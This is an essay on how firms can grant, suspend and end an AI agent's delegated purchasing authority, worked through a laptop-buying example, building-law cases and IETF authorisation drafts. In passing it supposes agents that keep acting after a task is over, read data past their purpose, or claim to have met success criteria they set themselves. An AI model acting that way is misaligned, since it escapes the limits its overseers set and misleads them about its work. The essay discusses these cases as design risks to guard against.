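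Sometimes an owner stops replying. People delegate work so that they don't have to attend to it, so a satisfied owner and an absent one can look the same for weeks. Suppose a firm has 200 budget owners, and ten of them have lost touch with their projects. All ten are silent for a fortnight, but so are 38 of the other 190, because they are on holiday, busy or content with the work. If the firm ended every grant whose owner was silent for a fortnight, it would end 48, and only ten of those, about one in five, would belong to an owner who had lost touch.

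Silence is a good enough reason to ask her a question. If the agent writes, "I'm about to order the chairs. Do you still want them?" and she doesn't answer within five working days, that is stronger evidence than her earlier silence, because the question called for a reply. But she may still be in hospital, so the grant should be suspended and the question should go to her manager. The grant should end only if the manager says so.

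Commercial tools cover part of this. According to Microsoft's *Manage agent lifecycle and access*, Agent 365 helps administrators identify inactive agents, flag agents that have no owner and block risky ones. The flag for a missing owner should help when someone leaves. It would presumably help less when the owner is still employed but has stopped paying attention. Inactive agents are also less of a worry than active ones that nobody is watching.

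### Changes of policy

A change of purchasing policy is harder to detect than it looks. It has a definite text and usually a definite date, but the people who write the policy are rarely the people who program it into the purchasing system. If the document changes on 1 April and the software on the 15th, the agent follows the old rules for two weeks. The software can also apply a policy too early, on the day someone publishes it, when it was meant to start a month later.

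It is harder to decide which existing grants a new policy should end. Suppose a firm bans a supplier after learning that it uses forced labour. Every further order does the harm that the ban is meant to prevent, so the ban should end any grant to buy from that supplier, even a recent one. Now suppose the firm decides that two managers must sign each new grant instead of one. Applying this to old grants too would interrupt a lot of work that a manager has already looked at, for a modest gain. A useful test is whether the people who wrote the policy would object to an order placed tomorrow under an existing grant. They would object to an order from the banned supplier, but probably not to one made under a grant that only one manager signed.

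Many rules belong to neither type, because they change what the delegate has to do under the grant without changing the grant itself. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes AgentBound, a system that handles such rules. It checks each action against the agent's permissions, the owner's rules of behaviour and a description of what the action does on the site concerned, then applies the strictest result. In one example, an agent has permission to launch an advertising campaign but has to wait for a person to approve it, because the owner's rules require a review. A firm could change those rules mid-project without changing the permission. Kaul and colleagues have designed a benchmark for the system but have not yet reported results from it.

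Policies often don't specify which grants they affect, so the firm needs a default. In Silverlock's model, a change to a task's template applies only to future tasks, while a running task keeps its original limits. That is reasonable for ten-minute tasks, but under a three-month grant it could leave an old rule in use for months. For long grants, it is safer to check each order against the rules in force on the day the agent places it, and to end the grant only when the new policy expressly withdraws it.

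### Work that never finishes

Some delegated work recurs with no set end. In Silverlock's example, an agent compares a new report with the ledgers each night. His model treats every run as a new task with its own ten-minute grant, which ends when that run is done, but something has to keep authorising new runs.

AgentBound separates the two levels. The owner signs a standing delegation, which names the agent and sets its maximum permissions, schedule and final expiry date. The agent can't act on this document directly. At the start of each cycle, the system fetches the latest version of the owner's rules and uses the standing delegation to issue a short-lived task delegation. If the owner changes a rule on Tuesday afternoon, Tuesday night's run follows the new version without anyone having to reauthorise the agent. If she revokes the standing delegation, there are no more runs.

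This limits the damage from a stolen credential and keeps the rules up to date, but it doesn't show when the arrangement has become pointless. Suppose the firm moves its accounts to a new system in June and forgets about the nightly job. The agent keeps comparing two ledgers that no longer change, finds no discrepancies and reports success. Every cycle is complete and correct, so a manager glancing at the log would conclude that the agent is working well.

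A standing grant therefore needs an ending that does not depend on the work. One option is to limit the number of uses. For example, an AP2 payment mandate can allow a maximum of twelve monthly payments, which suits a year's supply of printer paper and forces someone to reconsider after the twelfth. The maximum is optional, so a buyer who leaves it out has to rely on the budget or the expiry date, if she set either. Another option is to let the grant last only while the reason for the work holds, such as while the old ledger is still the firm's official one. The person who renews the grant should also have to answer a question about its use, such as who read last month's summaries, so that the firm can stop producing them if nobody did.

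### Forty laptops

An invented example brings these events together. A firm is opening an office, and on 2 March the budget owner lets an AI agent buy 40 laptops for up to $60,000, an average of $1,500 each. She will leave the firm on 20 March, though nobody knows this yet. The firm's purchasing policy will change on 1 April. She could write the grant like this:

| Wording in the grant | Type | What follows |
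|---|---|---|
| The agent has bought 40 laptops. | Ending event | The agent can't order any more. |
| The sponsor of the new office cancels it in the project register. | Ending event | Ordering stops for good, and a separate grant covers cancelling open orders. |
| A new purchasing policy expressly withdraws grants of this kind. | Ending event | Ordering stops for good. |
| The person who approved this grant still controls the new office's budget. | Standing condition | If this stops being true, ordering stops until her successor renews the grant. |
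| The new office is not on hold. | Standing condition | If this stops being true, ordering stops until the sponsor lifts the hold. |
| Total spending, including tax and delivery, stays within $60,000. | Limit on orders | The agent has to ask before placing an order that would exceed it. |
| Each order follows the purchasing policy in force on that day. | Limit on orders | The system refuses an order that doesn't, and the grant continues. |
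| The grant ends on 30 April in any case. | Time limit | Ordering stops for good. |

Spending the $60,000 is not an ending event. If the agent has spent it all on 38 laptops, two new employees still have no laptop, and a person has to decide whether to find another $3,000. The owner's silence is not in the table either. If she stops replying, the agent can ask whether she still wants the laptops and pass the question to her manager.

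Suppose that by 18 March the agent has bought 25 laptops for $36,000, with 15 laptops still to buy and $24,000 left. Two days later the budget owner leaves, so the first standing condition fails and the agent can't place the second order. The first order is unaffected, because she had authority when the agent placed it. Her successor takes over on 26 March, reads the grant and renews it.

From 1 April, the new policy requires three written quotes for any order above $10,000 and two managers' signatures for any new grant. The 15 remaining laptops will cost about $21,600 at the earlier price, so the agent has to collect three quotes before it buys them. The signature rule does not affect the agent's grant, because the successor renewed it in March.

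If she had taken over on 6 April instead, she would have needed a second signature only if her renewal counted as a new grant rather than the lifting of a suspension. Treating it as a new grant seems better, because she is lending authority that she didn't hold before and can read the new policy when she renews. Whichever rule the firm chooses, the grant should state it, or the agent could sit idle while two departments argue about it.

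To pay through AP2, the owner would need to sign one pair of mandates for 25 laptops and $36,000, and another for 15 laptops and $24,000. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, an open checkout mandate can't be split across several checkouts because of the risk of duplicate orders, so a merchant would reject an order for 25 laptops under a mandate for 40. No merchant would see both pairs, so the firm has to keep count of the laptops in its own grant.

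She should also wait to sign the second pair until the agent needs it. If she signs both pairs on 18 March and lets them run until 30 April, a merchant could properly accept the second pair in April, weeks after she has left. The mandate would meet all its conditions even though the firm's own grant might still be suspended.

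## Deciding what counts as finished

The laptop grant ends the agent's power to order once it "has bought 40 laptops". The budget owner could take that to mean the day the supplier accepts the order or the day 40 people have working laptops, which can be weeks later. In a simpler version of the purchase, the agent orders all 40 at once for $57,600, and the supplier accepts returns for 30 days after the last delivery.

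| Date | What happens | Who might call the purchase finished | Powers still needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | The supplier accepts the order | The purchasing clerk, whose job is placing orders | Pay, chase deliveries, return goods, read records |
| 3 March | The firm pays | The accounts clerk, who has nothing left to pay | Chase deliveries, return goods, read records |
| 16 March | 38 laptops arrive | The office manager, if only 38 people have started work | Chase the last two, return goods, read records |
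| 30 March | The last two arrive | The storekeeper, who has counted 40 boxes | Return goods, read records |
| 2 April | A technician finds one faulty | The technician, for the 39 that work | Return the faulty one, read records |
| 29 April | The return window closes | The auditor, if no return is still open | Finish any open return, read records |

Even if all six people had the same complete file, they would still disagree about which fact in it matters, so more information would not lead them to agree.

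### Vague thresholds

Builders and their clients have long argued about when a building is complete, because almost every new building has something wrong with it. In an English case described by the law firm Mayer Brown (2019), the student housing company Mears agreed to lease two blocks of flats in Plymouth for 21 years at £1.6 million a year. Either Mears or the landlord could withdraw if there was no certificate of practical completion by 11 September 2018. The parties left the decision to issue it to the "sole professional discretion" of a certifier, Costplan.

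The work ran more than a year late, and the builder made 56 rooms over 3 per cent smaller than the drawings showed, which the parties had agreed to treat as a material difference. Costplan still intended to certify practical completion, and Mears sued to stop it. *Material breach of contract and practical completion* (Way, 2019) reports that Mears ultimately wanted to escape the lease. The landlord stood to lose its tenant and more than £33 million in rent.

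The Court of Appeal held that the small rooms breached the contract but did not automatically prevent completion. The 3 per cent figure determined whether a change in size was material, not whether the breach was serious enough to hold up the certificate. A building is practically complete when it has no visible defects except trifling ones, and what is trifling is a matter of degree. The certifier has to consider whether the client can take possession and use the building as intended, but being able to live in it is not enough to make it practically complete.

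The court remarked that practical completion is "easier to recognise than define", though the parties had not agreed on whether it had been reached. In a 1970 case, Viscount Dilhorne took the phrase to mean that the builder had done all the construction work, while Lord Justice Salmon took it to mean that the client could move in and use the building. According to CMS's *Court of Appeal clarifies meaning of "practical completion"*, the appeal judges in the Mears case set a much higher bar than the trial judge had, even though both courts ruled against Mears.

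### Partial success

On 16 March the firm has 95 per cent of its laptops, but the percentage doesn't show whether the missing two matter. If only 38 people have started work, nobody is waiting for one. If the missing two are for the payroll clerks, the whole office may be paid late. Other jobs have no useful halfway point. If a merger needs 40 signatures and an agent collects only 38, the merger can't go ahead.

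Under the Mears judgment, an item the builder hasn't finished counts the same as one he has finished badly, so a missing laptop and a broken one raise the same question. It also doesn't matter whether anyone can fix the defect. A room that will always be slightly too small may be a trifling defect, while a missing fire door may hold up the certificate even if a joiner could fit one in an hour. So an agent hasn't necessarily finished just because it can do nothing more about a shortfall, although there may be no reason to leave it with any authority.

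### Records that stand in for the goal

Software can't see whether an office is ready for its staff, so it must rely on something it can read, such as an order number. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of systems that act on spoken requests, separates several events that people often treat as one, although one doesn't guarantee the next: choosing a tool, using it, observing a change outside the system, and verifying that the user got what she wanted.

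The laptop agent could go wrong at each step. It might submit an order that the supplier's website drops. The order might go through with the wrong delivery address. All 40 laptops might arrive at the right office with keyboards for another language, and the delivery record would show no problem. Tests and AI judges can check later steps, but they also make errors.

Sometimes one entry in a record can mean two different things. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (Wang and Liu, 2026) describes an order system that marks an order "cancelled" both when the customer cancels it and when the payment times out. An agent handling the purchase should stop if the customer cancelled, but should probably try again if the payment timed out. If it sees only "cancelled", it can't tell which to do.

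### Later reversals

Wang and Liu also ask what should happen if a successful payment arrives after the timeout. By then the agent may have seen that the order was closed and bought another 40 laptops, so the firm could end up with 80. Conversely, the supplier can accept the order on 2 March and then cancel it on 5 March because it has run out of stock.

People can then disagree about whether the agent finished on 2 March and the supplier undid its work, or whether it never finished. On the second view, the agent could claim that its power to buy never lapsed. A firm can avoid this dispute by specifying that an ending event stays final even if someone later reverses it, so the agent needs a new grant to try again.

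### Defects found late

The faulty laptop is different, because it may have had the fault since it left the factory. In that case, only the firm's knowledge of the laptop changed on 2 April.

In building law, a hidden defect can't prevent practical completion, because nobody knows about it when the certifier decides. A High Court judge took nearly the opposite approach in a dispute that later reached the English Court of Appeal as *Thomas Flohr v Frontiers Capital I Limited Partnership* (2024). An investment partnership stopped doing business in 2010 and returned its partners' capital. In 2021 its managing partner, a company, sued Flohr over events between 2002 and 2005, alleging that he had concealed key parts of the claim. Flohr replied that the company could not sue on behalf of a partnership that no longer existed.

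The judge, Master Brightwell, held that the company still had authority. The claim was an asset nobody had dealt with, so the winding up was not complete, even if every partner believed it was. On appeal, Flohr's lawyers objected that this would leave former partners tied to each other indefinitely, because another asset could always turn up.

Each approach suits its setting. A tenant has to know when the lease begins, so a certificate that any hidden crack could invalidate would be of little use. In Master Brightwell's view, a partnership's claim shouldn't be lost just because the partners overlooked it. For an agent's power to spend money, the building rule is safer, because otherwise the power might never clearly end. The firm can treat the faulty laptop as a new and much smaller job. The Master's ruling also limited the preserved authority to steps reasonably required to wind up the partnership,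 which would not include suing someone who had no money.

### Grantors who want different things

In a laptop rollout, the head of facilities wants a laptop on every desk by opening day, the IT department wants every machine to pass its security checks, and finance wants the invoice to match the delivery. Wang and Liu distinguish organisations in which one person finally accepts the remaining risk of a software change from those in which several independent authorities must each accept it. Counting signatures doesn't show which kind a firm is, because a director may be able to approve a purchase even if the five managers who usually sign it object, and one security officer may have a veto that nobody can override.

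If the head of facilities has the final say, the purchase is complete when she accepts it. If the IT department must also accept it, the purchase is complete only when both have done so, and a slow department can keep the grant open for weeks. The firm can reduce that risk by letting any one approver end the power to spend, while still requiring all of them to agree before the purchase is declared a success. Wang and Liu's distinction is theoretical, and they have yet to test it in real organisations.

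### Goals with no last step

Some disagreements come from the verb in the instruction. In a 1957 paper, the philosopher Zeno Vendler sorted verbs by their relation to time. As *Verbs, Times and Objects* explains, walking is an *activity* in his scheme, because it can go on for an hour but has no point of completion. Walking to the shops is an *accomplishment*, because it has a set end point, and reaching it counts as success. Someone who stops walking has walked, but someone who stops walking to the shops may not have walked there.

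In linguistic terms, buying 40 laptops is an "accomplishment", an event with a built-in end. *Modeling progress* (Nadathur and Bar-Asher Siegal, 2022) uses the term "culmination condition" for the point after which such an event can't develop any further. A 41st laptop is therefore a new purchase that the original authority doesn't cover. "Buying laptops", without the number, is an "activity", and an agent with that instruction could keep buying until the money ran out.

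Keeping everyone in the office supplied with a working laptop is different again, because the goal is to maintain a state, which can lapse but never finish. The goal might be met on 30 March and unmet on the 31st, when somebody spills coffee on a keyboard. If the grant is worded "make sure the new office has laptops", one agent could reasonably stop after the last delivery and another could still be replacing machines three years later. Keeping the office supplied therefore needs an end point set from outside the work, as the nightly ledger check did.

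Vendler's test helps a grantor notice that she has written an instruction with no end, but it is less useful for deciding when a task that does have an end is finished. "Getting the office ready" passes the test for an accomplishment, yet people could still disagree about whether the office was ready.

### Ending different powers on different dates

People have more reason to dispute a completion date when a lot depends on it. According to the law firm Michelmores, practical completion under a building contract generally stops the client from claiming further damages for delay and passes the risk of damage to the client. It can also trigger payments. A firm that delegates authority to an agent doesn't have to make so much depend on one date.

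If the whole laptop grant ended on 2 March, the agent couldn't send back the faulty machine a month later. If it all ended on 29 April, the agent could keep ordering for 58 days after buying everything the firm wanted, with $2,400 of its $60,000 budget left, enough for another laptop. Any date in between would leave some of both problems.

The power to buy should therefore end on 2 March, when the supplier accepts the order, and the power to pay on 3 March. The agent needs the power to chase deliveries until 30 March and to start returns until 29 April. It may need to read the order and refund records a little longer, until the refund for the faulty laptop arrives.

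The *Partnership Act 1890*, the statute at issue in the Flohr case, similarly lets partners keep their authority after dissolution only as far as they need it to wind up the partnership's affairs and complete transactions they had already begun. The same exception would help if the agent started a return on 28 April and the replacement arrived on 6 May. The grant's general time limit of 30 April would otherwise end the agent's authority while one laptop was still in the post, so the owner should let it finish any return it has already started.

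The power to read won't always be the last to end. The order records are fairly harmless, but the finance chief's research agent was reading unpublished company accounts, so its power to read should have been among the first to end. Extra end dates also take effort to maintain. One date is enough if a person handles all the returns and the agent only places orders.

### Four closure gaps

*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) proposes sorting what is still unsettled before an agent acts into four *closure gaps*: what the request means, what evidence the agent may rely on, what method it may use and whose authority it needs. Each gap is a probability. If there is a 70 per cent chance that the instructions make the meaning clear enough for a certain kind of action, the gap in meaning is 0.3.

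Their example is a request to rebook a trip because a supplier has moved a meeting. To close the gap in meaning, the agent needs to know who is travelling and when she must arrive. Its evidence must be the current travel policy and seat information less than 15 minutes old. The permitted method includes holding a fare and releasing it if approval doesn't come. The agent has authority to act alone only if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the extra cost is at most $200.

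Here is how the gaps apply to the faulty laptop on 2 April, if the budget owner left on 20 March as before:

| Gap | Question | Next step | What may stay unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Does "bought" require 40 working laptops? | Ask the budget owner | She has left, and may never have thought about faults |
| Evidence | Which counts, the delivery record or the technician's test? | Get the latest test result | The test may miss other faults |
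| Method | How should the agent send the laptop back? | Use the firm's approved returns process | The firm may prefer a refund to a replacement |
| Authority | Who can accept 39 laptops and a refund? | Refer it to the owner's successor | IT may claim the decision too |

Distinguishing the gaps is useful if it changes what somebody does next, and in the simpler cases it does. Another test of the laptop can show whether the battery works, but finding out who may accept a refund means asking the new budget owner. An agent that knew only that the task was "unclear" might keep rereading its instructions instead of emailing someone who could answer.

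Identifying the four gaps helps much less when people want different things. Suppose everyone accepts that the battery lasts four hours, but IT calls that a fault and finance doesn't. The dispute looks like a gap in meaning, so the agent asks what "working" means and gets two answers. It then looks like a gap in authority, so the agent refers it to someone senior, who still has to make the choice that the two departments couldn't. Checking for gaps also doesn't reveal a hidden fault, so all four could have seemed closed on 30 March.

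Armesto and Kolb accept much of this. They write that their method moves ambiguity to where people can inspect it, and that some norms remain contested. They report no experiment, and signs such as repeated questions or refused permissions are only indirect evidence of a gap's size. For now, the four gaps are a sensible checklist for deciding whom to ask.

Another part of their proposal is more useful for ending powers separately. It lets an agent act alone only if the action is likely enough to meet all four kinds of condition, and the required probability rises with the harm the action could do. Suppose the firm thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a step falls within what is left of the grant. If it requires 50 per cent for reading the order record and 95 per cent for spending $1,500, the agent can look up the warranty but has to ask before it buys a replacement. As doubt grows about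 whether the task is over, the agent therefore loses the power to spend without asking before it loses the power to read the record.

### Whether better specification removes the dispute

A lawyer or engineer might blame these disputes on careless drafting. If the owner had written "40 laptops, delivered and passing the IT department's standard test", the storekeeper and the technician would have had nothing to argue about. The Mears judgment partly supports this view. The court accepted that parties can set limits that bind a certifier, and it refused to read such a limit into the lease because the wording wasn't clear enough.

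Drafting the definition early also lets people agree on it more honestly, because they don't yet know which of them it will help. When Mears signed, it presumably expected to want the flats, and it only later gained from finding them incomplete.

Mears and its landlord had agreed on an exact number, 3 per cent, but it didn't settle whether an undersized room would block completion. They could have written that any room more than 3 per cent too small would do so. That would have been clear, but it would have let Mears abandon a 21-year lease over one room, and Lord Justice Coulson said it would be "commercially unworkable" if every technical departure from the drawings blocked completion. Parties sometimes choose a vague term because they wouldn't want anyone to enforce a precise one. Long specifications also take time to write and check, which is hard to justify for something as small as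 one faulty laptop.

On 2 March, the budget owner can decide whether "bought" means ordered or delivered, whose test counts as acceptance, whether 39 laptops and a refund would be enough, and when each power ends. She can't yet know which machine will fail, or that the firm will hire only 36 people and so prefer a refund to a replacement. Some facts like these will be obvious to everyone in the office but hard to prove to an outsider.

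For those, she can still choose who will decide, by what date, and what the agent should do if nobody answers. The laptop's return window closes on 29 April, so she might give her successor until the 22nd to choose between a refund and a replacement. If her successor hasn't answered by then, the agent should return the laptop for a refund, because the firm can buy another one in May but can't reopen the return window.

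## Writing the conditions so that software can check them

The budget owner's successor can take days to choose between a refund and a replacement, but the purchasing system has to check whether the grant still covers an order as soon as the agent tries to place it. The grant therefore has to be worded as tests that the system can run on records.

The tests fit together simply. For an action *a* at time *t*:

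> allowed(*a*, *t*) = covered(*a*) **and** *t* < *T* **and not** ended(*t*) **and** *c*₁(*t*) **and** … **and** *c*ₙ(*t*)

Here covered(*a*) checks the limits on the action itself, such as its price, and *T* is the time limit. The term ended(*t*) is true if any ending event has occurred at or before *t*. Each *c* is a standing condition, which the system tests at *t* itself.

In the original laptop purchase, the budget owner left on 20 March and her successor renewed the grant on 26 March. On 23 March, the time limit was still weeks away and no ending event had occurred, but the agent couldn't order because the budget condition was false. On 27 March it could. If the sponsor had cancelled the office on 23 March and changed her mind on 27 March, the agent still couldn't have ordered, because ended(*t*) stays true once any ending event has occurred.

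A programmer can erase this difference by accident. If she codes the cancellation as a check that the project's status is not "cancelled", she has written a standing condition, and anyone who resets the status restores the agent's authority. To prevent this, the system has to keep a record that the cancellation happened.

### When a lookup gives no answer

Sometimes the system can't tell whether a condition is true. The project register may be down, or the copy of the finance department's list may be a week old. The test then needs a third value, "unknown". A chain of conditions joined by "and" is false if any of them is false, true if all of them are true, and otherwise unknown. So on 1 May it doesn't matter that the register is down, because the time limit has passed and that alone makes the chain false.

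The system needs a rule for when the overall answer is unknown. For example, the project register might be down for two hours when the agent is ready to order the last 15 laptops on 2 April.

| Rule for "unknown" | If the firm still wants the office | If the sponsor cancelled it that morning |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The agent orders on time | The firm has 15 laptops to send back |
| Suspend | The agent orders two hours late | The register comes back, shows the cancellation, and the order stops for good |
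| Refuse | The order fails, and the agent has to submit it again | The order fails |

The right rule depends on the action. If there is a 1 per cent chance of an unseen cancellation and returning the laptops would cost $2,000, allowing the order costs $20 on average. That is more than the $5 cost of a two-hour delay, so the system should suspend the order. Looking up a delivery date after a cancellation does almost no harm, so the system might as well allow it. This reasoning assumes that outages happen by chance. If someone can block the register on purpose, an "allow" rule lets them extend the grant, which is another reason to suspend spending during an outage.

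Suspension works badly if the answer never arrives. If nobody records whether the office is on hold, the order will wait until the grant expires on 30 April. A suspension should therefore have a deadline, after which the system sends the question to a named person.

McGuinness proposes storing the purpose of a grant in a separate record, and wants agents to stop if the service holding those records is unavailable. He accepts that this will sometimes halt legitimate work. For frequent, low-risk calls, however, he lets the system assume that a grant is valid until it receives a message ending it. In effect, this is a rule of "allow", because the system will keep accepting calls if that message is lost. He requires a fresh check before high-value or irreversible actions, which seems the right limit on that rule.

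### Earlier attempts to tie access to a task

Computer scientists worked on this problem long before AI agents. In *Task-Based Authorization Controls*, Thomas and Sandhu (1997) objected that ordinary access rules record who may do what to which object but leave out the work in progress. Thomas and Sandhu attached permissions to the steps of a task. A permission switches on when its step begins, allows a limited number of uses and then switches off. If the permission to order the laptop allowed only one use, a second order would fail even if nobody had noticed that the purchase was over.

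This method can detect that a delegate has completed a step or used up its allowance, but not whether the step achieved anything. An order sent to the wrong address counts the same as one sent to the right address. Somebody also has to list the steps beforehand, which is difficult when the delegate chooses them as it goes.

*The UCON_ABC Usage Control Model* (Park and Sandhu, 2004) separates checks made before access from checks that continue during it, and it lets the system withdraw access partway through. Using the access can also change the facts being checked, as when a phone call runs down prepaid credit.

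Suppose the finance chief's research agent starts a three-hour export of company accounts at 1:55, five minutes before the board approves the presentation. A check made only before access would let the export run until 4:55, while a continuing check on the board's decision would stop it at 2:00. Usage control can detect a change in any fact the monitor can read, but the export will continue if nobody enters the board's vote in a system.

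McGuinness presents his proposal as a practical version of this model. However, the conditions in his sample record are tested once per action, which in Park and Sandhu's terms is a series of checks before access. The export would pass its only check at 1:55. In his follow-up post, McGuinness also asks that the program running the agent be able to pause or stop work already under way.

In *Purpose Control*, Petković, Prandi and Zannone (2011) proposed examining the logs afterwards. They represent a purpose as a process model, which sets out the steps and their permitted orders. A program then replays the log to check whether the entries could have come from a run of that process. One of their concerns was that someone in a hospital might open a patient's record in the name of treatment and use it for research.

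A model of the finance agent's job might list its steps as reading figures, drafting slides, waiting for the vote and filing the result. An auditor who compared the log with this model would see that the reads at 2:05 came after the vote and don't fit. This partly solves the problem of the clean log, provided the log includes the vote and links it to the same task as the reads. But it doesn't stop the agent from making those reads, and it can't catch a doctor who treats the patient properly but also uses what she read for her research. A sensible departure from the expected steps will also look like a violation unless the model allows for it.

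In *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012) proposed a way to check, without a fixed list of steps, whether actions were for a stated purpose. They argued that an action is for a purpose if it is part of a plan for achieving that purpose. They modelled planning as a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to another situation, and a reward for how well the result serves the purpose. An auditor works out the plans with the highest expected reward and discards any that include actions no better than doing nothing. If the recorded actions fit none of the remaining plans, the auditor concludes that they were not for the stated purpose.

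Suppose the board has an 80 per cent chance of approving the presentation as it stands and a 90 per cent chance if the agent reads one more file. Reading the file is part of the best plan before the vote, but afterwards it can no longer affect approval, so the auditor counts it as a violation.

The conclusion is reliable only if the model is accurate. If the purpose includes answering the directors' questions that evening, the late reads have value again, so the disagreement about when the job was finished becomes one about the reward. A delegate planning to leak the accounts would also read them before the vote, so a match doesn't prove innocence. An honest delegate who plans badly can fail the test, which matters for AI agents because they often take detours. This approach is better suited to investigating a suspicious log than to deciding whether to allow the next request.

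### The fields of an Execution Mandate

McGuinness gives a sample of what he calls an *Execution Mandate*, in which a vice-president lets an agent find a backup logistics supplier between 1 and 15 October 2025.

| Field | What the example contains |
|---|---|
| Principal | The vice-president for supply chain, with a reference to her consent |
| Agent | One particular running copy of the purchasing agent |
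| Purpose | A sentence describing the job, and the business reason for it |
| Authorisation details | Searching a supplier website, viewing profiles and starting to register a supplier, for North American logistics on a standard contract |
| Conditions | The contingency programme is active, and the vice-president has no conflict of interest with the supplier |
| Lifecycle | A fixed expiry, and two ending events: the supplier's registration is complete, or the programme is cancelled |
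| Delegation | The agent may pass on narrower authority, one step further |
| Delegation chain | Any earlier grants leading back to a human, of which there are none here |

The example contains most of the logical form. The authorisation details determine which actions the grant covers, the conditions are standing conditions, and the lifecycle holds the ending events and the time limit. Each condition has its own consequence. If the programme stops being active, the system suspends the work and notifies someone, whereas if there is a conflict of interest, it halts the work and refers the conflict to a person to resolve. The purpose is included for people to read, and no test in the example depends on it.

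The example also shows how easily a precise ending event can be wrong. McGuinness first describes the job as registering a supplier and then preparing a purchase order for review. But the mandate ends when the registration is complete, so the agent would lose its authority before preparing the purchase order. The event's name also doesn't specify a supplier, so if a colleague registered a different company, a carelessly built system could treat her registration as the end of the agent's task. McGuinness offers the field names only as illustrations, but a real grant would need to tie the event to a particular case number and place it after the last step.

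Cancelling the programme appears twice, once as an ending event and once through the condition that the programme is active. The repetition is useful because the condition still stops the agent's next action if the cancellation message gets lost. But the condition only suspends the work, so if someone later reactivated the programme, the agent would resume under a grant that should have ended.

### The states of a mission

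In the OAuth version of the proposal, an agent requests a mission by submitting a goal, the services it needs and an expiry date. The authorization server works out a specific set of permissions, and the approver consents to those permissions rather than to the goal alone. The server then stores a fingerprint of the goal and another of the permissions, so that an auditor can detect later changes. Whether the permissions suit the goal depends on the server's local policy, and the fingerprints don't prove that they do.

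In McGuinness's example, an agent reconciles invoices from the third quarter of 2026 and posts adjustments of less than $500. The agent's request can include success criteria, such as "All Q3 invoices reconciled", but only for the approver and auditors to read. He forbids the server to use them to give or withhold authority. The approver consents on 15 October, and the mission expires on 31 December. If the agent finished on 20 October, the mission would stay active for another 72 days unless somebody revoked it. That is a weakness in a proposal designed to tie authority to a task. But it is sensible to forbid the server to act on the criteria, because it would have to interpret them, and the agent might be the one claiming to have met them.

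The request can also cap the number of times the server issues tokens. In the example, the cap is 200 and each token lasts five minutes, so an agent working without a break would run out of tokens after 16 hours and 40 minutes, whether or not it had reconciled anything. The cap protects against endless renewal, but it does not depend on whether the task is complete.

In his wider architecture, McGuinness adds two states, suspended and completed, to the OAuth draft's active, revoked and expired. Only an active mission can produce new tokens, so the other four states have the same immediate effect. People need the separate names to know whether they can resume the work and, later, why it stopped. The OAuth draft also requires software to treat any state it doesn't recognise as inactive, so a program written before the "suspended" state existed would refuse a suspended mission, which is the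 safe response.

### What the IETF drafts mean by a mission

Other engineers writing for the Internet Engineering Task Force use "mission" more loosely. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, define it as the task or objective an agent will pursue, usually stated in ordinary language. They expect somebody to translate it into specific permissions before the agent asks for access, but their draft does not cover that step. In their account, an agent works until it reaches a stopping condition, which the language model or the agent's own program determines. A mission in this sense is therefore an instruction to the agent and has no state that a server can check.

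The AAuth protocol comes closer to McGuinness's meaning. In Hardt (2026), *AAuth Mission*, the agent proposes what it intends to do, and a "Mission Authority" approves the proposal and may add to it. Every later authorisation is judged against the approved mission. McGuinness reports in *AAuth now has a mission layer* that missions have since become part of the main AAuth protocol, which answered his earlier complaint that the protocol had no clear place for lasting authority over a task.

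*Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of the need to revoke access by task, though it proposes no mechanism for doing so. A woman asks her assistant to plan a picnic, and it gets access to her calendar, a map service and a park's booking system. She should be able to say "Cancel the picnic planning" and end all of that access without disturbing the assistant's other jobs. OAuth's standard revocation request covers one token at a time, so the developer would have to keep a list of which tokens belong to the picnic.

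Three more drafts stay closer to existing OAuth. *Policy, Lifecycle, and Intent Extensions for OAuth Rich Authorization Requests* (Chen and Su, 2026) would let a structured request tie an authorisation's lifetime to an outside process. *Rego Policy Language for OAuth 2.0 Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) would put rules for the agent's behaviour inside the same kind of request. *DAAP* (Kumar, 2026) combines human consent, restricted tokens and limits on renewal, and leaves budgets and event delivery to other specifications.

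| Draft | Date of version | Intended status | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuinness, Mission-Bound Authorization | July 2026 | Standard | 7 January 2027 |
| Kasselman and colleagues | July 2026 | Informational | 7 January 2027 |
| Hardt | April 2026 | Standard | 4 October 2026 |
| Chen and colleagues | August 2026 | Informational | 13 February 2027 |
| Chen and Su | April 2026 | Standard | 24 October 2026 |
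| Liu and colleagues | June 2026 | Standard | 11 December 2026 |
| Kumar | August 2026 | Informational | 3 March 2027 |

All seven are individual drafts, so "Standard" is the status their authors hope for, not one the task force has approved. A firm that builds on any of them should expect the details to change.

### From business words to records

Even a finished standard would leave the firm to connect its own language to its own systems. Here is how the budget owner might translate four lines of the laptop grant:

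| Wording in the grant | Test that software can run |
|---|---|
| The agent has bought 40 laptops. | The number of laptops on accepted orders has ever reached 40. |
| The sponsor cancels the new office. | The project register contains a cancellation by the sponsor for this project. |
| The person who approved this grant still controls the budget. | The finance department's list names her beside this budget code, and the copy is less than a day old. |
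| The new office is not on hold. | The register's status for this project is something other than "on hold". |

Each test adds a detail that the wording left out, such as the word "ever" or the age of the copy. These four are also the easy ones to check, because people already keep the records for other reasons.

"The contingency programme is active" is harder for software to check. The sample mandate relies on a status field for the programme in the procurement system, but a firm may have no such field. The programme might consist of a budget line, a weekly meeting and three people who know about it. Those people could say whether it was active, perhaps with some hesitation, but the software would have nothing to look up.

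Other facts are recorded in a system that access control doesn't read. In another of McGuinness's examples, an analyst has an agent audit her team's travel claims. Halfway through, somebody makes her a required approver for one of the claims. The agent is now using authority she granted to audit a claim she has to approve, which breaks the firm's rule on separating those duties. The expenses system records the assignment, but nothing passes it on to the identity systems.

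McGuinness calls this translation an open problem. He suggests that firms keep a structured record of current business, such as active negotiations and open contract renewals, and test conditions against it. Business systems would report events to the service that holds the mandates, and that service would check whether an event ends one. This division of work is sensible because a ticketing system shouldn't need to track which agents depend on a ticket. But the record will become inaccurate if the people running a negotiation don't report that it has ended.

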